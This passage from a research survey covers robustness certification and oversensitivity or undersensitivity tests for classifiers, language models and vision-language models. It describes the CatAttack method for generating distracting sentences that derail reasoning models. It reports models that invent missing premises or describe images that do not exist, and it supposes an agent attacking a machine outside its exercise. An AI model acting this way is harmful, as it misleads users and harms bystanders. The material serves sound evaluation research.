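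Welbl and colleagues could settle this for sequences of up to 12 tokens by trying every deletion. The adversarially trained model was correct and satisfied the rule on 31.90% of these examples, close to the beam search figure of 32.14%, but the proof succeeded on only 5.13%. The model trained with interval bounds satisfied the rule on 20.68%, and the proof succeeded on 19.29%. At least on short inputs, the adversarially trained model satisfied the rule more often, but this was much harder to prove. Beam search may be less reliable on longer inputs, where it covers a smaller share of the possible deletions.

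The proof was also much faster than searching. For 300 SNLI examples on one graphics card, an ordinary run took 2 seconds, the proof 3 seconds and beam search 505 seconds. Trying deletions one by one took nearly 13 hours, even with a limit of 200,000 per example.

### Whether the rule asks too much

Welbl and colleagues call their rule conservative and mention a stricter one, under which confidence would have to keep falling as more words are deleted. Even the milder rule is demanding, since a very simple classifier can violate it. Suppose a classifier scores each word of a review, averages the scores, and answers "positive" if the average is above zero. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, the average is 0.83, which gives a confidence of 0.70 when treated as a logit. Deleting the third word raises the average to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82.

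Deleting the lowest-scoring word raises the average unless all the scores are equal, so this classifier obeys the rule only when every word has the same score. It would still break the rule if the third score were 0.5, because deleting that word would raise the average from 1.17 to 1.5. Yet its behaviour is reasonable. In the first case the third word was a criticism, so the review is more positive without it. A classifier that adds the scores instead of averaging them obeys the rule whenever no word counts against its answer, but it also breaks the rule on mixed reviews.

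The same problem can arise with sentence pairs. "A man seems to be sleeping" supports "A man is asleep" less firmly than "A man sleeping" does, so deleting "seems to be" should raise the model's confidence. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, such as "somewhat", but reply that these words are very rare in their datasets. That answers the objection about hedges, but not the broader objection about words that count slightly against the answer.

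The rule also counts a rise from 0.900 to 0.901 as a failure, just like a confident answer to the single word "did", so the 2.83% figure for ordinary training doesn't mean that the model behaves absurdly on all the other examples. The share of the premise that a search can delete better measures how serious the problem is.

The rule is also too weak in one way. A model that ignores the premise satisfies it on every input, because removing premise words doesn't change the model's confidence. This matters on SNLI because its hypotheses contain shortcuts. A rule closer to the original complaint would limit a model's confidence on fragments that can't support any answer, but someone would have to decide which fragments those are.

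### Proofs against typos and synonyms

Proofs against perturbation usually set a weaker requirement: the model's answer must stay correct under every change within the budget, though its confidence may change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) applied such a requirement to text classifiers in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowing a few synonym substitutions or a few typos.

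A box is a poor starting shape for this, because it includes the case where every word changes at once. For a two-word sentence, the point (0, 0) can represent the original, (1, 0) a change to the first word and (0, 1) a change to the second. The smallest box around these points is a square that includes (1, 1), where both words have changed. Huang and colleagues start from the triangle between the three points instead. To allow two changes, they double the length of its sides, so it just reaches (1, 1). After the first layer they use ordinary interval bounds.

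Their results show how misleading a failed attack can be. The table is for a sentiment classifier that reads character by character. The attack, HotFlip, can make up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The last column comes from trying every allowed combination of typos.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the worst typos |
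|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The worst typos defeat the adversarially trained model on most sentences, even though it appears to be the most robust model when tested with HotFlip. In one case HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flipped the answer from negative to positive. With synonyms, the gap between HotFlip and the worst case was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, probably because there are fewer versions of each sentence for an attack to miss. Three synonym swaps give at most 5,136 versions of a test sentence, compared with up to 1.4 million for three typos.

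Like the robustness proof for the digit classifier that disagreed with people, these proofs are only as good as the list of allowed changes.

### Bounds for transformers

Huang and colleagues used shallow convolutional networks and expected interval bounds to loosen in deeper ones. Welbl and colleagues name two obstacles to verifying deletions on BERT. The model is deep, and it splits some words into pieces, which complicates deletion.

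*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses linear bounds instead of fixed limits. A linear bound records how a number depends on the input, so effects that cancel in the real network can also cancel in the proof. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary with the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. The 2020 method always uses the same one of these two bounds.

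In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao use a mixture of the two, (1 − α)q + αk, and adjust α by gradient descent to tighten the final result. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. At six layers, the largest perturbation they could verify was up to 3.6 times as large as with the 2020 method. But on one dataset, the average time to find it rose from 11 seconds to 974. For TinyBERT, it took between three and five minutes.

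These guarantees are still narrow. They cover only changes that move a single word's embedding a limited distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few real words may lie within that distance, and they say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original one on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Nearby inputs produce overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much between them. This argument doesn't require analysing the network.

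For noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, give the standard guarantee. The answer can't change for any perturbation whose ℓ₂ size is at most

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The program estimates the shares by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 95%. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not the original network.

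Text requires a different kind of noise. *SAFER* (2020) replaces words with random synonyms and takes a vote among the model's predictions on the altered texts. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random, which gives guarantees against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions.

Deletion is simple to analyze when the attacker only substitutes words. Suppose each copy loses each word with probability 0.9. If the attacker substitutes r words, a share 0.9ʳ of the copies will have lost all of them, so the attack doesn't change those copies. The vote share of an answer can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. With two classes and an original share of 0.95, the answer still wins after five substitutions, because its share is at least 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54. With six, the guaranteed share falls below one half.

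*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts. It ran RoBERTa 5,000 times per text, which took two to four seconds on an A100 graphics card. An edit in this table is one word inserted, deleted or substituted, and wrongly classified texts count as zero.

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Average number of edits covered |
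|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 69.25% | 56.98% | 0.99 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 |
| Spam | 98.02% | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 99.16% | 97.88% | 5.65 |

The film reviews average 231 words, so the guarantee covers edits to only about 1% of the words in a typical review. It holds for any edit within that limit, including inserting "not". If that insertion reverses the meaning of a short review, the guarantee proves that the classifier's prediction will stay the same.

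### Certified deletions mean something else here

Researchers have certified transformers against deletions, but not in the sense Welbl and colleagues meant. Zhang and colleagues list input reduction as a deletion attack, and their method can guarantee that BERT's answer stays the same after a limited number of deletions. AdaptDel gives RoBERTa a similar guarantee. But in discussing input reduction, Feng and colleagues objected that answers stay the same after too many deletions. Smoothing by deletion even depends on this behavior, since it trains a classifier to give the right label from about a tenth of the words.

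This kind of smoothing also can't prove that confidence never rises. With a deletion rate of 0.9, a given word is missing from 90% of a text's copies, so deleting that word in advance could raise an answer's vote share from 0.80 to as much as 0.80/0.9, or 0.89. Because the method can limit the rise, it would suit a version of the deletion rule that allows some rise. No one appears to have proved the original rule for a transformer yet.

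### Large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can also run on a commercial language model. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered copies of each input. The average radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for grade-school arithmetic problems.

These figures are weaker than they look. A language model first shortens each input to its most important words, and the radius applies to that shortened text. The bound also includes a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that represents how stable the answer is when the program replaces hidden words. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius, so the guarantee's reliability depends on the value chosen for γ.

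The proof also has a gap. It assumes that if two texts agree on the visible words, the program will fill in the hidden ones identically. But the program replaces each hidden word with a synonym of the original, and an attacker may have changed the hidden words. The radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

All these methods certify a choice from a fixed set of answers or a single final answer. Free text is harder to certify because changing one token affects the probabilities of all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses laboratory instructions to illustrate a second difficulty. Most changes of wording are harmless, but a change from 2.3 grams to 2.2 may matter, so a certificate can't just require identical text. The paper's guarantees cover changes to the training data, but not changes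 to the prompt.

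## Running the searches on large language and vision-language models

Every search described so far needs a program that can tell whether the model's answer has changed. With a classifier, that takes one comparison. A large language model writes free text and may word the same answer differently each time, so a tester has to decide what counts as the same answer before starting the search.

### When two answers count as the same

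The same output can count as changed or unchanged, depending on the test. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, told models to answer in a clipped style and compared each answer with one the same model wrote without this restriction. They checked whether the final answer was correct, and used a separate model to judge whether each text followed from the other. For six models that normally write out their reasoning at some length, 51.9% of the clipped texts gave the correct answer but failed the second check. A search that compared only final answers would accept most of these texts as unchanged, while one that required the texts to imply each other would reject them all. The second test is strict, because an explanation that leaves out a step no longer implies the longer version.

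Another option is to score how similar the outputs are. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible while keeping the output similar, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their embeddings. The best of their three methods cut the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B to 4% of their length on average, with a BERTScore of 0.89. For Qwen2.5-32B, the three methods cut them to between 17% and 25%. The search weighted length and similarity equally, so it would accept a 0.1 drop in similarity for removing slightly more than another tenth of the prompt. Juston and colleagues warn that such scores can miss nuances. One wrong number in a long answer barely changes the score, so 0.89 doesn't establish that the advice stayed the same.

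It is safer to use a result that a program can check, if the task has one. *SkillReducer* (2026) shortens the descriptions that an AI agent uses to choose between stored sets of instructions, called skills. It tests each shortened description by checking whether the agent still chooses the right skill.

Randomness in the model's output is another problem. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but Alfageeh and colleagues cite work in which accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs at supposedly deterministic settings. A search that tests each deletion only once can therefore accept a bad one by luck. If a shortened prompt works 70% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing one test, a 49% chance of passing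 two out of two, and about a 3% chance of passing ten out of ten.

Companies that sell access to a model often hide its weights and token probabilities, so testers can't compute gradients or exact importance scores. Testers can estimate the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly, but the standard error can still be up to 5 percentage points after 100 runs, and input reduction would need an estimate for every word at every step. Methods that need only a yes-or-no result from each test, such as ddmin, are more practical.

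### Shortening the examples in a prompt

Alfageeh and colleagues wrote a program, DD-FSM, that applies ddmin to a few-shot prompt, which is one that contains worked examples of the task. The task here is to turn requests for Python code into logic. For example, a request for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the sums of consecutive numbers becomes a set of numbered constraints, such as "takes a list of numbers" and "returns a new list", and a formula that joins them. The prompt contains two worked examples and some instructions, and is 1,749 characters long.

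The search shortens this text and leaves the new requests intact. After each deletion, the program tries the prompt on two test inquiries, each containing two requests, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Preserved.** The logical expressions for both inquiries match those from the full prompt, and match again when the program repeats the run. The deletion stands.
- **Lost.** The model fails to produce the two expressions that an inquiry requires. The program undoes the deletion.
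- **Unresolved.** The model produces expressions, but they differ from the original ones or fail to match on the repeat run. The program undoes the deletion here too.

| Model | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 84.3% |
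| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.8% | 78.4% |

Over these twelve runs, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average. It removed the largest share, 72.6%, from the notes on how the two example requests relate to each other, and a smaller share from the labels and constraints.

The shortened prompts that Alfageeh and colleagues found do not always preserve the output, although the paper says they fully do. When the researchers ran each model ten more times with its shortened prompt, only four of the six models matched the original output every time at temperature 0, and only three did at 0.5. Checking each deletion twice will let through some prompts that work only most of the time, and the risk grows with the length of the search.

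They also found that larger models tolerated more deletion, by about 4.3 percentage points for every ten billion parameters. Size accounted for 54% of the variation between runs, and "model family" accounted for 91%. They attribute the effect of family to architecture and training. But their family variable has a separate value for each of the six models, so the 91% mainly shows that two runs of the same model gave similar results.

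The shortened prompts often worked on other models, though seldom perfectly. When one model's prompt was run on another at temperature 0, 22 of the 30 pairings gave usable output, and eight matched the original completely. The prompt from Qwen-2.5-32B worked on no other model. All these results come from one prompt, two inquiries and open models of modest size, so they may not hold for other tasks or for the leading commercial models.

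### Whether a redundant prompt is a failure

A model that needs only a third of a worked example isn't necessarily behaving unreasonably. The example shows what the output should look like, and people can pick up a format from part of an example. The requests that determined the answer were still complete, whereas deleting "Broncos" from the Super Bowl question removed the word that determined the answer.

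Redundancy is a failure when the deleted text should affect the output. In the case Alfageeh and colleagues illustrate, the search deleted an instruction not to repeat the example in the response. The output may have stayed the same because the model wouldn't have repeated the example anyway, or because it ignores the instruction. Replacing the instruction with its opposite can distinguish these explanations, which deletion can't do.

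The test inquiries also limit what the search can detect. Suppose a shop's prompt contains a rule about refunds over $500. If none of the test inquiries mentions a refund, the search will delete the rule as redundant.

Deleting words by a fixed rule gives a very different impression of how much text models need. Adeyemi and colleagues tried this on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with questions on arithmetic, science and common sense. Their mildest filter removes words such as "the", "of", "and" and "can", and the next keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. The shorter prompts usually didn't save money. With the mildest filter, GPT-5.4 read 15.3 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18.0 more, which raised the cost by 15.4%.

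Newcomb and Kalita found the same difference with arithmetic problems. Some of the errors that a fixed rule causes don't reflect a flaw in the model. For example, the second filter deletes "not", which may reverse the correct answer while the answer key stays the same.

### Questions with a premise missing

A cleaner test removes information needed to answer a question and checks whether the model answers anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. For three sets of maths and science problems, they deleted all the text before the final question. A model passes if it abstains, which includes admitting uncertainty or pointing out what is missing.

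Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all now superseded. Some were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The study compared two of these, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. A language model graded the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people checked, so small differences in the results mean little.

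Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards definite answers is to blame. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, provide more direct evidence. They scored Qwen3-8B on 274 problems that lack a premise, giving more credit for more helpful ways of handling the gap. After reinforcement learning that used complete problems and rewarded only correct final answers, the model's score fell from 22.81 to 8.66. The same training raised its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 83.69% to 93.85%.

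A model's written reasoning often identifies the information missing from a problem. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that gives the price after the sixteenth minute, when it drops to 20 cents a minute, but omits the initial price. Models often write that this price is missing, then assume one and give an exact dollar amount. When Qwen3-4B identified a missing premise in its reasoning, it still gave an answer more than 40% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. Failures like these seem to arise when the model chooses how to respond, after it has detected the flaw in the problem.

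A tester can delete the question from a multiple-choice item and leave only the options. Suppose the options are 3.2 metres, 3.2 seconds, 32 metres and 6.4 metres. The first shares its number or its unit with each of the others. Test writers often make wrong options by altering the right one, so 3.2 metres is a sensible guess. A model that must choose an option can therefore beat chance without doing anything unreasonable.

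The same defence applies to some missing premises. A problem need not state that a week has seven days, and a model may recognise a well-known problem and supply the missing part correctly. The defence fails for the payphone problem, where neither the problem nor common knowledge determines the initial price. The defence also covers only the answer, so a model that fills a gap with a guess should still tell the user it guessed.

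### Questions without their image

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked them 200 questions about pictures without supplying any. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmarks, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro described medical images that didn't exist, it reported disease more often than not, including heart attacks and melanoma.

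Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the pictures removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. That figure needs a correction for guessing, because on a yes-or-no benchmark a model that is 70% accurate with pictures would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with up to five options, GPT-5.1 was 61.5% accurate with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If accuracy is measured from the 20% expected from guessing among five options, it kept 57%. That share is still large, which shows that the text often reveals the answer.

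For a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the models were only 15% to 23% accurate with images, about the chance level. Besides questions answerable from the text alone, the filter deletes easy questions and questions that a model guessed correctly, so these low scores exaggerate how badly the models use images.

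Results from other studies vary widely. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical questions with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by only 5.6, or three or four questions. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images reduced accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that, on chest X-ray questions that need the image, every system using it did better than a text-only control. Because an average can hide changes in both directions, *JMed48k* (2026) counts the questions that a model answers correctly only with the image separately from those that it answers correctly only without it.

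A doctor can also suggest a likely diagnosis from a case history alone, so a correct answer without the image may be a reasonable inference. Asadi and colleagues accept that models use images and that not all high scores are invalid, but they argue that a model should ask for a missing image instead of describing one. This matters because an upload can fail without the user noticing.

### Erasing only the evidence

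Removing the whole image changes everything in it at once. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the relevant part. They took scans and colonoscopy pictures in which experts had marked a lesion, and used an image-editing model to fill the marked area with plausible tissue. They then asked vision-language models questions such as whether the picture showed a polyp or an abnormality.

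A model might respond to traces of the editing instead of the missing lesion. The researchers therefore made a control version of each picture, in which they edited an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They call their main measure the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

A response counts as "denied" if the model says the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. The gap is 1 for a model that always denies erased lesions and never denies intact ones. It is 0 for a model that gives every picture the same answer, or one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing.

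The researchers tested nine commercial models, including several released in autumn 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Lesion pictures answered correctly | Erased lesions still reported | Findings reported on lesion-free pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
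| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The models have similar ordinary accuracy, but how often they report an erased lesion differs by 20 percentage points, so a standard benchmark would not show most of this difference. When Gurram and colleagues replaced the picture with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better image. This looks like progress since the tests by Asadi and colleagues, but part of it may come from the instructions, which allowed the models to ask for a better image, among other responses.

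Something in the rest of the picture must have prompted the reports. The wording of the question also affected how often the models made them. In colonoscopy pictures, the models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp and 52.4% when it asked about any abnormality, though a "yes" to the broader question could be correct if the picture showed another problem.

Some of the erasures had also failed, since two specialists who didn't know which pictures had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased pictures. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). The sample is small, but even the lower end of that range would be a serious failure. The question was whether the picture shows a lesion, so reporting one is wrong even if surrounding tissue or a surgical instrument makes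 it more likely.

### Irrelevant sentences and changed instructions

For oversensitivity, the simplest attack on a language model adds text that has nothing to do with the question. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that make a model fail on maths problems in general, so that one sentence works on many problems. Their method, CatAttack, works as follows:

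1. One model, GPT-4o, proposes a distracting sentence.
2. A cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, tries to solve problems with that sentence added.
3. Another model checks the answers.
4. The researchers try the most effective sentences on stronger models, such as DeepSeek R1.

One successful sentence was "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", which more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Like Jia and Liang's distractors, it doesn't change the right answer.

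Rajeev and colleagues report that wrong answers increased by more than 300% overall. Read literally, that means more than four times as many errors, although The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* describes it as a tripling. A relative figure can also make a small effect look large. If a model normally gets 2% of problems wrong, four times as many errors means it gets 8% wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones.

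Rewording the instructions can also change a model's accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either asking the question alone or adding that the image was missing and telling the model to guess. Accuracy was lower in most categories when the model was told to guess, even though it had the same evidence in both versions. Mentioning the benchmark's name, which has no bearing on the right answer, raised accuracy significantly. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned patterns specific to the benchmarks.

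Changing the instructions had less effect on how often models reported erased lesions. Gurram and colleagues tried a cautionary prompt, solved examples, more reasoning and sharper images on three of their models. Under every condition, each model still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions.

### Maths problems whose usual solution no longer works

One way to test for undersensitivity is to edit a maths problem slightly so that the familiar method no longer works. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues had twelve doctoral students write two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard version looks just as similar to the original but needs a different method.

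One original problem is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and each must sit next to the previous presenter. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, which leaves ten choices for the second presenter and two ways to arrange the neighbours. That makes 20 of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

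| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

These models are old, and the table doesn't show how current models would do. Even for the old ones, the drop overstates the problem, because the hard versions are also harder problems. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version, and judged that 40% came from applying a memorised method where it didn't fit. If that sample is typical, such errors affected at most about 9% of the 279 problems. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard version, since the example suggests the wrong method.

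### Replaying a scenario with an agent

For a model that acts as an agent, the tester compares actions instead of answers. Suppose an agent is told to break into a practice system, and in one run it also attacks a computer outside that system. The tester can replay the run from just before the attack, changing one fact by telling the agent that the computer belongs to a real person with no connection to the exercise. That fact ought to stop the attack. If, over many replays, the agent attacks as often with this fact as without it, the agent is undersensitive to it.

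The tester can also describe the situation to the model separately and ask whether an attack would be harmful. If the model answers yes but still attacks in the replay, the problem is in how it chooses its actions. Qwen3-4B failed similarly when it identified a missing premise but still answered.

Such a result would be less clear if the model didn't treat what the tester told it as true. It might attack a real person because it treated them as part of the exercise, or hold back only because it treated the situation as a possible test.

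### Training models to abstain

Feng and colleagues trained classifiers to spread their probability evenly when the input was a fragment. A language model can do something more useful, such as ask for what is missing. Tong and colleagues reward five kinds of response to a problem without a premise:

| Response | Example for the payphone problem | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the premise | "What was the initial price per minute?" | 1.0 |
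| Gives a conditional answer | "$4 plus 16 times the initial price" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "The problem can't be solved as stated." | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | "Assuming 30 cents a minute, $8.80" | −0.3 |
| Invents the premise silently | "$8.80" | −1.0 |

They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise. Its score on their 274 test problems rose to 51.73, compared with 8.66 after training on complete problems alone. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic was 91.50%, about two points lower than with the answer-only training. A simpler method, which rewarded the model for writing "I don't know", scored 48.72 and reduced arithmetic accuracy to 88.02%. The reward and the test use the same five categories, so part of the advantage may come from practice with this marking scheme. The penalty for a stated assumption is also debatable, since a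 user who reads "assuming 30 cents" can correct the assumption.

Li and Gu used a single problem, the payphone call, and no labelled answers. They start with two copies of a model. One copy stays fixed and receives an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain otherwise. The other copy gets no instruction and writes 32 responses to the problem. At every token, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token v:

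Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p belongs to the copy in training and q to the fixed copy with the instruction. The sum is zero when the two agree. Training reduces the sum's average over the responses, so the model learns to behave as if it had the instruction. After ten such updates, Li and Gu tested the model on 744 questions about maths, history and science.

| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
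|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| With the instruction, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |

The instruction alone achieves about 70% of the improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, so it makes sense to try that first if the prompt can be edited. Training on the payphone problem produces a larger improvement but makes the model wrongly abstain on 3.2% of answerable questions, which the unchanged model never did. The gain disappeared when Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained on the complete problem, so it depends on the missing premise.

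The choice of problem also matters a lot. Li and Gu propose choosing one by how much the two copies disagree on it at the start. They compared the payphone problem with six others from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking, and it beat all six despite ranking only 541st of 599. The ranking therefore doesn't explain its success, and a newly chosen problem would probably do less well. The method was less stable on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose overall accuracy rose from 67.7% to 80.4% after four updates but fell to 73.1% after ten.

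*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3 model on problems with missing premises did not reduce the share of hard maths problems it solved, which went from 86.44% to 86.89%. However, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, so a model could wrongly abstain on several attempts without lowering its score.

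Gurram and colleagues applied the same idea to images. They trained MedScope-4B, a small vision-language model, on pictures with erased lesions and on control edits. On their main test, it wrongly reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and answered 84.9% of lesion pictures correctly, close to the commercial models. On pictures from other sources, it wrongly reported 8.3% of erased lesions but recognised only 47.6% of real ones, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

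The training also did not help MedScope-4B on unedited pictures. Gurram and colleagues tested it on 103 pairs of colonoscopy video frames, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in only one frame. Its gap was 0.243, no better than that of the model they had started from. A second version, also trained on unedited pictures, reached a gap of 0.612 on pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. But on the pictures from other sources, it reported 22.0% of erased lesions as still present, more than twice the first version's rate.
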